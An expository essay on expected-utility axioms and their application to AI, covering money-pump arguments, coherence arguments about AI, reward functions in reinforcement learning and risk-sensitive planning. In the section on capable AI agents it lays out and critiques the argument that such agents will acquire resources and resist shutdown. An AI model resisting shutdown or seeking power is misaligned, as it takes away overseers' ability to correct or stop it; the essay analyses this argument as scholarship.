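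Timidity can also make a decision depend on things the decision does not affect. If the total value of good lives has an upper limit, and distant galaxies already contain enough good lives to bring the total close to that limit, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people here would add very little value.

These are serious objections to a timid theory of moral value, which is what Beckstead and Thomas mostly have in mind. They are weaker against an individual whose desire for more years of life levels off. The four axioms allow either kind of utility function, so a person can satisfy them without being reckless.

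Recklessness conflicts with continuity if some outcome, such as eternal life, is better than every finite payoff. A reckless agent prefers a chance of some finite payoff, however tiny the chance, to any given sure thing, and must like the same chance of eternal life even more. Continuity requires that some chance of eternal life be small enough to be worse than the sure thing, but for this agent none is. Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, discusses a similar view, Fanaticism, which also covers disasters. It holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

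### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The four axioms guarantee an expected-utility representation only for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) consider agents with unbounded utilities who face lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Lin values money in proportion to its amount. She has a ticket for a version of the lottery that troubled Bernoulli. It pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. If the lottery paid nothing when the first heads came after toss n, the ticket would be worth $n to her, because each toss up to n adds $1 to the expected payout. The full lottery is better than every such version, so she values the ticket above any finite sum. But the lottery always pays a finite sum, so whatever she wins will be worth less to her than the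 ticket was.

A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket for an identical lottery, played with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. The trip to meet him costs $50, less than the $100 he is offering, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth toss and his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer, as she would have done whatever his coin had shown.

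Foresight would keep Lin from making this trip, but not from every loss of this kind. Suppose the stranger will visit her unless she pays him $50. If he comes, he will tell her how her own coin landed and then offer to swap tickets for $100. She knows she would accept, because any result would disappoint her, so she pays the $50 to keep him away. She could have kept her ticket for free by letting him come and refusing the swap.

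Lin obeys Savage's sure-thing principle when an uncertain question has finitely many possible answers, but not when it has infinitely many. Learning any result of the stranger's coin would make her prefer her own ticket, and learning any result of her own coin would make her prefer his. If the principle applied to both coins, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts independence because violating it leads to losing strategies or to refusing free information should also accept its extension to infinite cases, since Lin faces the same problems. Their argument is not meant to persuade Buchak, who also rejects the finite version. The extension rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. For instance, the aquarium is twice as good as the park if an even chance of going to the aquarium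 or staying at home is exactly as good as going to the park. An agent that gives every lottery a single number must therefore have bounded utilities.

But the extension does not require continuity. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She compares plans by their chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. She violates continuity because she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. Yet she never faces Lin's difficulty, because her preferences have only two levels, with little room for doubling within each. Russell (2020) generalizes this result in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, using lists of bounded utilities to represent preferences that satisfy the extended principle without continuity.

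Another option is to keep unbounded utilities and limit the lotteries the theory covers. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) replaces the usual bound on utility with a condition called truncation-continuity. His theory can handle some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, such as those that follow a bell curve, but only if their averages are finite. This excludes Lin's lottery, which has no finite average.

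### A norm or a mathematical convenience

Anand discusses continuity and completeness in a single chapter, which is natural because the theorem needs both axioms to give each lottery a single number. To defend the cautious version of his thesis for continuity, he only needs to show that the arguments for the axiom fail.

Many supporters of expected-utility theory have offered little argument for continuity. Fishburn thinks the main reason for assuming it is that it lets us measure utility with ordinary real numbers, though he sees some common sense in it too. He reports that many theorists regard it as a technical convenience. Russell and Isaacs share that view and deny that rationality requires continuity.

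Violations of continuity are almost impossible to observe. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for a dollar might still accept a risk of one in a billion. For any finite set of lotteries, we can reproduce lexicographic choices with a single utility function by giving the first consideration a large enough weight. Suppose a woman refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for $100 because she puts survival above any sum of money. She would also refuse if she valued her life at $1 billion, and her choices would differ only for much smaller risks or much larger sums. Continuity is therefore a fairly harmless assumption for someone modelling behaviour, but this gives the woman no reason to change her preferences.

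### Whether an exploiter can profit

Gustafsson tries to supply such a reason in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He first uses the other three axioms to narrow the possible violations of continuity to two kinds: either the agent ranks B above every lottery that carries any risk of C, or it ranks B below every lottery that offers any chance of A. He then designs a series of trades for each kind.

The woman who refuses every risk of death has the first kind of preference. Suppose she has a lottery that will pay her $2 but carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of execution. An exploiter offers to remove the risk for 50 cents, which would leave her with $1.50 for certain. She prefers that to $1, and she prefers $1 to any lottery with a risk of death, so she pays. She would pay the same 50 cents if the risk were a trillion times smaller, so the exploiter collects a fixed sum for a change that will almost certainly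 make no difference. Someone with the second kind of preference, like Maggie, would pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of the prize she values most.

To conclude that these agents are irrational, Gustafsson needs a new principle, which he calls Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent does not pay a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to end up with just what it would have had for free. He calls the result "almost a money-pump argument". He concedes that the new principle may be less plausible than the one behind his other money pumps, but still finds it compelling.

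It falls short by more than this suggests. The scholar who paid the dean $20 to keep his contract could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer, but the woman has to pay to get rid of her risk. If she refuses, she might die, and by her own standards 50 cents is a good price for avoiding that. We can say she wasted her money only if we assume that some risk of death is too small to be worth 50 cents. That is what continuity requires of her, so the argument assumes much of what it sets out to prove.

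Gustafsson anticipates the objection that the payment makes sense if she thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a dollar. He answers that she should then pay any finite amount for the slightest reduction in risk, which he considers fanatical. Many people will agree, and the woman who gives up $180,000 a year to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk illustrates why. But an agent with unbounded utilities can satisfy continuity and still give up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize. Ruling out fanaticism requires a limit on utilities as well as continuity, and none of the four axioms provides one.

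## Whether capable AI agents must maximise expected utility

Gustafsson uses imaginary exploiters to argue about what rationality requires. Writers on AI have used similar stories to predict that sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, because they would lose too much otherwise. Whether rationality requires the axioms does not settle whether this prediction is true.

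### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro made an early version of the prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps travelling in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects that an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself will look for all its weaknesses in advance, whereas competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that someone is already exploiting.

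Yudkowsky (2017) develops the argument through examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one, a hospital administrator with $100 million wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. Unless his choices are consistent with a single price per life, whether or not he has one in mind, he could have spent the budget better, apart from complications that arise when an option costs more than he has left.

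We can set out the whole argument as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms will, in some situations, give up something it values and get nothing it values in return.
2. A sufficiently capable AI agent will not do that.
3. A sufficiently capable AI agent will therefore satisfy the axioms, so we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals, and for most goals it helps to have more resources and to avoid being shut down.
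5. A sufficiently capable AI agent will therefore tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

Omohundro drew the last conclusion even for a chess-playing robot, which wins no games while it is off.

### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky appeals to a "large family of coherence theorems" to support the claim that violating the axioms leads to losses. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) went through the theorems that writers on AI cite and found none that establishes that claim.

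| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern; Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey, a theorem of the same kind | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it revises them in the wrong way when it learns something. | Any constraint on preferences |
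| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities. | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a chance. | Any argument that preferences must be complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky thinks it is the real argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has an infection, and her options have these utilities:

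| Option | Patient is infected | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 4 | 0 |
| No drug | 0 | 4 |
| Half dose | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin to choose between a full dose and no drug has an average utility of 2 whether or not the patient is infected, so it dominates the half dose. The half dose is also never the best option, whatever probability the doctor assigns to an infection. The full dose is undominated, and it is best if she thinks infection is more likely than not.

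But this example takes the utilities for granted. Thornley points out that the theorem applies only to an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The comparison with the coin toss also averages utilities over known chances, which critics of independence refuse to do. The theorem gives an agent that already maximises expected utility under risk a reason to use probabilities under uncertainty, but it doesn't show why the agent should maximise expected utility under risk.

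Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected-utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he assumed that an agent without circular preferences must be able to rank all its options. Thornley says he also overlooked continuity.

A commenter on Thornley's essay offered a small theorem that does start from avoiding losses. Suppose an agent names the most it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, with a negative price if it would need compensation. The agent is safe from money pumps if it never loses money overall on a series of moves that ends where it started. A safe agent that would pay up to $2 to move from A to B and $3 to move from B to C must demand at least $5 to move from C back to A, so its preferences contain no cycle.

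Thornley accepts this proof but replies that ruling out cycles is far from enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, an agent that demands $5 to move from A to B, and another $5 to move back, cannot lose money by going back and forth, but no pair of values for A and B explains both prices.

The commenter also objected that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. That is true, but completeness is one of the assumptions in dispute, so leaving it out makes the argument seem stronger than it is.

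### Policies that prevent losses

Without a theorem, the argument has to rely on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson assumes it in his money pumps for the other axioms. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid the money pumps for completeness by refusing any option that is worse than one it turned down earlier.

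Thornley also argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy rules out B, so the agent would have to act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew this choice was coming would have taken A.

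Gustafsson thinks that options no longer available shouldn't affect a rational choice. This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems will do. A system only has to remember what it has turned down, and being highly capable wouldn't prevent that.

The same is true of independence. In Yudkowsky's money pump for Allais's choices, a coin toss decides whether you play a game, and a switch determines whether the game pays $1 million for certain or $5 million with probability 0.9. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set the switch to the riskier prize. If you get to play, you pay another penny to switch it back. An agent that foresees the second payment can leave the switch alone. Gustafsson's pumps are harder to avoid, but an agent that sticks to its plans can avoid those too. For continuity, even Gustafsson offers only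 "almost" a money pump.

The claim that violations lead to losses is therefore most plausible for circular preferences. An agent with circular preferences can also protect itself by sticking to a plan, but to do so it must at some point turn down an option it prefers.

### Whether the losses would matter

A capable agent may have little reason to remove a violation of the axioms, even one that could lead to a loss. To carry out Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, control the order of the offers, and convince the agent that the offers are coming. Someone in that position could probably cheat the agent more easily by lying about the goods. An AI system that buys supplies for a company could satisfy every axiom and still overpay because the seller knows more about the market. If the system instead had a preference cycle that no seller had discovered,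 its developers might save more money by improving its price forecasts than by removing the cycle.

Omohundro's traveller wastes petrol even if nobody exploits him, so some losses are more likely than they would be if they required an exploiter. But he could avoid this one by making a rule not to return to any city he has left, without deciding which of the three he likes best overall.

Satisfying the axioms also takes resources. Omohundro himself says that a self-improving AI will have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute for complicated problems. He replies that if a powerful AI is not visibly defeating its own purposes, we may reasonably treat it as coherent, because we would not notice its subtler mistakes either. This is a good reason not to expect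 to outwit such a system. But an agent with preferential gaps and a good policy for avoiding losses would not visibly defeat its own purposes either, and it still would not have a single utility function.

Human beings are some evidence that the pressure to maximise expected utility is weak. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that people still violate expected-utility theory in Allais's choices, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that this may not tell us much about AI, since computers have quickly learned other things that took humans that long.

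A more defensible version of the argument is that capable agents will tend to avoid losses they are likely to encounter and can easily avoid. Such agents may come close to maximising expected utility in familiar situations but violate the axioms in unfamiliar ones.

### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah objects to a later step in the coherence argument. He argues that even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, we cannot infer from this whether they have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

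Grace illustrates the first premise with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the creature makes exactly the movements it would in fact make, and 0 to every other history. The creature then maximises expected utility by twitching as it does. We could construct such a utility function for any behaviour. As with Anand's translation theorem, describing the options finely enough makes every apparent violation disappear.

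This also affects the premise about losses, because an agent that seems to have wasted money may have wanted that sequence of trades. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her if she wanted the trip.

The coherence argument therefore faces a version of Anand's dilemma. If agents can care about any detail of a history, we cannot identify a loss from behaviour alone, and we can predict nothing from the conclusion. We can identify losses and make predictions if we assume that agents care only about certain outcomes, but then the argument depends heavily on that assumption.

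One possible restriction is that utility depends only on the final state of the world. This excludes the creature that values its own twitches, but it also excludes the traveller, who ends up at home with less money. A looser restriction is that the agent assigns a value to the state of the world on each day and adds up the values:

U = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ),

where sₜ is the state on day t and v is the same function every day. This allows the traveller to value her days in Paris and go home when she can no longer afford the hotel. But it excludes Omohundro's traveller, if all he cares about is which city he is in and how much he spends on petrol. Going round in circles cannot give him a better average day than staying in his favourite city, and it costs more.

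Even this restriction does not imply that an agent will seek power, because v could assign a high value to days on which the agent twitches. To predict that it will seek power, we have to assume that it values something in the outside world that it can get more of with extra resources or time. For example, a chess robot can satisfy all four axioms whether it cares about the total number of games it will ever win or only about winning the game it is playing. In the first case, it has a reason to resist being shut down, because it would win fewer games. In the second, it has no reason to object to being shut down when the game is over.

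There are good reasons to expect some AI systems to care about such outcomes, since developers often train them to achieve results and customers pay for those results. But these reasons come from facts about training and markets. The commenter on Thornley's essay similarly holds that we cannot argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone and need a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed, though the commenter thinks there are plausible arguments for this.

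### Grace on the pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that an agent can be coherent without seeming goal-directed, but she argues that coherence can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. We may be able to invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour even if the agent's actual preferences conflict. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We would expect the arguing couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off.

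In her AI example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. Perhaps the program wanted this series of purchases. But if it was trying to get a good membership and save money, and weighed these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change.

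Grace describes three ways such conflicts could lead to more coherent agents. The agent may correct its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may correct them, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with less waste. A company, for instance, achieves less in any direction if each new chief executive reverses the last one's policies. An agent that wastes less will usually pursue its goals more effectively, so Grace thinks coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed.

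This is a reasonable reply to Shah, though Grace admits she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It also applies only to some systems. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes, an entity may lack the kind of preferences its choices could thwart.

The pressure also need not produce complete preferences. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. If it buys at 15 and sells at 10, it loses five blue balls each time, so Grace suggests that it is likely to settle on a single price, such as 12. But it could also avoid the loss by buying only below 10 and selling only above 15, without deciding what a red ball is worth.

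### Whether self-modification or training would complete preferences

An AI that can rewrite itself could remove its violations of the axioms, but it may not want to. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the expected-utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, always want to reform.

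Baumann gives the example of Fred, who has circular preferences about lunch. Fred currently prefers pizza to saltimbocca. If he reverses that preference to break the circle, he will order saltimbocca whenever a restaurant offers only those two dishes, although he now thinks it is the worse one. He may accept this to avoid being exploited, but only if exploitation is likely enough.

An agent with preferential gaps has a different reason to change. Suppose it has two utility functions and will receive one of two offers, each equally likely.

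| Offer | Change in first utility | Change in second utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +4 |
| Average if it accepts either offer | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The agent has no preference between accepting and refusing offer X, and the same is true of offer Y. If it keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it will refuse whichever offer it gets. But before it knows which offer is coming, it prefers the plan of accepting either one, because that plan raises both utilities on average. An agent that keeps what it has therefore misses an improvement it could have had by planning ahead.

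If it adopts the better plan, it will act as if it had combined its two utility functions into one, for instance by giving them equal weight. This is probably the best argument that capable agents will come to look as if they had complete preferences. But the agent can adopt the plan without filling the gaps in its preferences. Many other weightings would also lead it to accept both offers, and it might use a different one in its next decision. An agent that follows Petersen's rule already rejects any plan that is worse than another it could have followed, so it has nothing further to gain here from a single utility function.

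Training could also push a system towards the axioms. If a reinforcement-learning environment scores a system on its final state, minus any penalties incurred on the way, a system that incurs penalties by going in circles will score worse than one that stays put. Training will then tend to remove the cycle, even if nobody exploits the system and the system never examines its own preferences. But training penalises only the losses that occur in the training environment, and it does not distinguish a system with complete preferences from one with incomplete preferences and a policy for avoiding losses. Other kinds of training can push a system away from the axioms. If developers train a system to predict what people choose, and most of those people make Allais's choices, the system will score better by violating independence.

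## Reward functions and the axioms behind them

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI agents in which the designer expresses a goal as a reward function. The agent moves between states by taking actions, and the reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, usually after multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 total 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. An agent that follows the best policy maximises expected utility, with the total reward as its utility. The axioms therefore limit which goals a designer can give the agent.

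In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward.

If a goal is just one desired way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the desired policy depends only on the current state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for every action it would take and −1 for every other action. Grace's twitching creature maximised utility by the same trick. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward function should also rank the other policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. The hypothesis can fail under this stricter requirement.

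### A fifth condition

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires. It treats a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). One policy is better than another if the histories it produces are always better beyond some length.

If these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives every history a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience.

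To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a condition they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a single experience, and let A and B be two ways things might continue after it. The condition requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which is the same for every A and B. We can state this without mentioning strength of preference, by using lotteries:

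1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t then A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t then B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

When γ(t) = 1, for example, a fair coin flip between "t then A" and B is exactly as good as one between "t then B" and A. If t is a day of waiting, the agent doesn't mind whether it has to wait for A or for B.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some reward function r and discount γ represent them through the rule

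u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is any history and the empty history has a utility of 0. Suppose that A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4, and t has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.5. Then "t then A" is worth 4 and "t then B" is worth 1, so the gap of 6 has shrunk to 3.

The new condition excludes any goal in which an experience reverses the agent's preference between two possible futures. Bob, who wanted a salad because he had just eaten a steak, violates it unless his state includes what he has eaten. The condition also excludes goals in which an experience makes the difference between two futures matter more than it did before.

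Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler condition, memorylessness, under which the past never changes which future the agent prefers. Together with the four axioms, this condition implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their own condition if γ(t) may exceed 1, but their theorem covers more cases because the agent need not observe the full state of its environment.

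Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, to get a sum of rewards with no multipliers. Under additivity, the agent can improve each part of a history separately, ignoring the parts that are already fixed. A still stronger condition makes the value of a history depend only on where it starts and ends. This condition suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

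As Bowling and colleagues say, these theorems neither confirm nor refute Sutton's hypothesis. The theorems replace it with the question of whether every goal satisfies the five conditions. Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity only by saying that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences, which Anand and the regret theorists would dispute. In response to experiments in which people violate the axioms, they say that a person's behaviour is distinct from their goal. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't account for people who keep Allais's choices after hearing the arguments against them.

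### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and must leave the light on in exactly one of them. Its state records only which room it is in. Two of its policies are good (on then off, and off then on) and two are bad (on in both rooms, and off in both). Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards in the two rooms. The good policies have values of

r₁(on) + γr₂(off) and r₁(off) + γr₂(on),

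while the bad ones have values of

r₁(on) + γr₂(on) and r₁(off) + γr₂(off).

Whatever the rewards are, the scores of the two good policies add up to the same total as the scores of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't both score higher than the bad ones.

The example is a version of one from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. They give another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such goals therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although a random set of policies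 may not resemble anything a designer would want.

The robot's goal violates the fifth condition, because whether "on" is better than "off" in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. The designer can fix this by including in the second room's state whether the first light is on, then rewarding the robot for doing the opposite. Reward machines work similarly. They are small automata that track chosen past events and issue rewards based on them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that they can express a goal of this type that Markov rewards cannot.

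Adding detail to the state is a form of redescription, and it removes the violation, as Anand's translation theorem leads us to expect. But it also makes learning harder. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so an agent whose state records everything rarely sees the same state twice.

Some goals depend on what could happen instead of what did. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A designer can write a suitable reward for any one environment by listing the states from which the agent can return. But the list changes between environments, so no single reward function works in all of them. This is a limitation when the designer doesn't know the environment in advance, which is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

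### Cautious agents

A designer may also want an agent to avoid risk. One way is to have it maximise the expected square root of its total reward, much as Bernoulli averaged the logarithm of wealth. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms, but its goal may still violate the fifth condition.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings, and it can choose between a certain payment of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 9 and nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain payment has an expected utility of √4 = 2 and the gamble only 1.5. If it has already earned 100, the certain payment has an expected utility of √104 ≈ 10.20 and the gamble about 10.22. The agent should now gamble, but a Markov reward cannot make its choice depend on past earnings unless the state records them.

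Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If two Markov reward functions with the same fixed discount of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable histories in the same way, then one function's totals are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. So a designer cannot turn a total into its square root or logarithm by rewriting the reward. Exceptions exist in environments where each state has only one possible past, because the state then determines what the agent has earned, but exploiting them would require detailed knowledge of the environment.

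Many researchers go further and use risk measures that violate independence. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that this measure is treated as a gold standard in banking regulation but is inconsistent over time.

A two-step example illustrates the inconsistency. A delivery robot earns $100 on a dry day. On a wet day, which is equally likely, it must choose between the main road, which earns $40, and a shortcut, which earns $90 or $10 with equal probability. The robot judges its options by their average earnings over the worst half of outcomes.

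| When it compares them | Main road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before it knows the weather | $40 | $50 |
| Once it is raining | $40 | $10 |

Before the robot knows the weather, the worst half of outcomes is all the wet days. The shortcut earns more on an average wet day, so the robot plans to take it. Once it is raining, the worst half consists of the unlucky trips along the shortcut, so the robot takes the main road instead. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $10 in advance to have the main road closed.

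Mixing both options with an even chance of $100 reverses the robot's preference, which violates independence. Conditional value at risk is related to Buchak's rule. With a share of one half, it matches her formula when utility equals money and r(p) is 0 up to p = ½ and 2p − 1 above that. Oddly, because r is flat up to p = ½, the robot's score would not change if dry days earned $1,000 instead of $100.

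Limits on expected harm cause the same problem. Suppose a robot must earn as much as it can while keeping its chance of a collision at or below 1%. Driving fast earns more but carries a 2% risk, and there is no work on half of all days. Before the robot knows whether there is work today, a plan to drive fast if there is carries a 1% risk, so it is allowed. Once work arrives, the risk is 2%, so the robot must slow down.

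Bowling and colleagues find such reversals harder to defend than a violation of independence alone. Their argument relies on a version of separability that Machina and McClennen reject, and a designer might reject it too. If she runs the robot every day and cares about the number of collisions in a year, the 1% figure is the relevant one, and she would want the robot to carry out its plan.

### What step-by-step planning can optimise

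Reinforcement learning relies heavily on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in each final state, then uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. This is efficient because the planner never has to compare whole plans. But it makes the delivery robot take the main road, because that is the better choice once it is raining.

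Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which measures of total reward this method can optimise exactly in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They first prove that any such measure must have two properties. The first is essentially independence, because the planner chooses an action in each state without considering what would have happened in the others. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference, because the planner also ignores what the agent has already earned.

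If the measure is also continuous, independence reduces it to an expected utility, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The second property then leaves only two kinds of utility, the total reward itself and an exponential function of it. For a cautious agent, the exponential measure is

−(1/k) log E[e^(−kX)],

where X is the total reward, E stands for the average and a larger k means more caution. With k = 0.02, the delivery robot scores the main road at 61.5 and the shortcut at 58.0 before it knows the weather, and at 40 and 35.5 once it is raining. It prefers the main road both times.

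This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate, who prove that no Markov reward can express an exponential utility. But they keep the discount fixed. If G is the undiscounted total, the utility 1 − e^(−kG) obeys the rule

u(t then h) = (1 − e^(−kr)) + e^(−kr)u(h),

where r is the original reward for t. This has the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive from memorylessness, with a multiplier that depends on the reward just received.

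The exponential measure avoids the conflict, but an agent that uses it treats a given gamble the same way whether it has earned $10 or $10 million, which is a strange kind of caution for most purposes. With ordinary discounting, the method also works only if the planner uses a different exponential function at each step.

A designer who wants to keep conditional value at risk has two main options. The first is to add the total earned so far to the state, a method that Marthe and colleagues credit to Bäuerle and Ott. The agent fixes a target at the start and tries to minimise its average shortfall. With a target of $90, the main road falls short by $50 on a wet day and the shortcut by $40 on average, so the delivery robot takes the shortcut as planned. For a suitable target, the plan with the smallest average shortfall also has the best conditional value at risk. But finding the target and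 tracking the total require much more computation. The measure also still violates independence, since no single target ranks every pair of plans correctly.

The other option is to reapply the measure at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) builds its risk measures this way, so if one plan costs the same now as another and is at least as good from the next step onwards, it is at least as good today. The delivery robot would score the shortcut at $10 on a wet day, then average over the worse half of a $100 day and a $10 day, which again gives $10. It would consistently take the main road. But $10 is the average over the worst quarter of all days, not the worst half. After ten 50-50 chances in a row, the robot could be judging a plan by the worst of 1,024 outcomes.

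According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that the exponential measure is the only one in a broad class that gives the same answer whether a risk is evaluated in stages or all at once.

More recent work develops methods within these limits. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, compute the best policies for every value of k and use them to approximate the best policy for conditional value at risk, or for the chance of reaching a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) applies dynamic programming to the discounted case, seeking the best policy that does not change over time.

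Other researchers have changed what the agent's preferences may depend on. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe work from 2025 that adds a running total to the state and so covers goals such as keeping a quantity within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets the agent's attitudes to time and risk depend on its whole history, but requires it to agree with its future self once it knows the next state. This dependence on history is close to Machina's view that risks already borne can still matter. The paper keeps completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, but gives up the idea that a goal is a sum of rewards.

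## Utility functions fitted to the choices of people and language models

Developers usually fit a language model's reward function to people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They rarely write the function by hand, because they cannot list in advance how good every possible answer would be. Researchers have used the same method to fit utility functions to the choices that language models themselves make between outcomes.

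### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the first stage assumes that people's choices follow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

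P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

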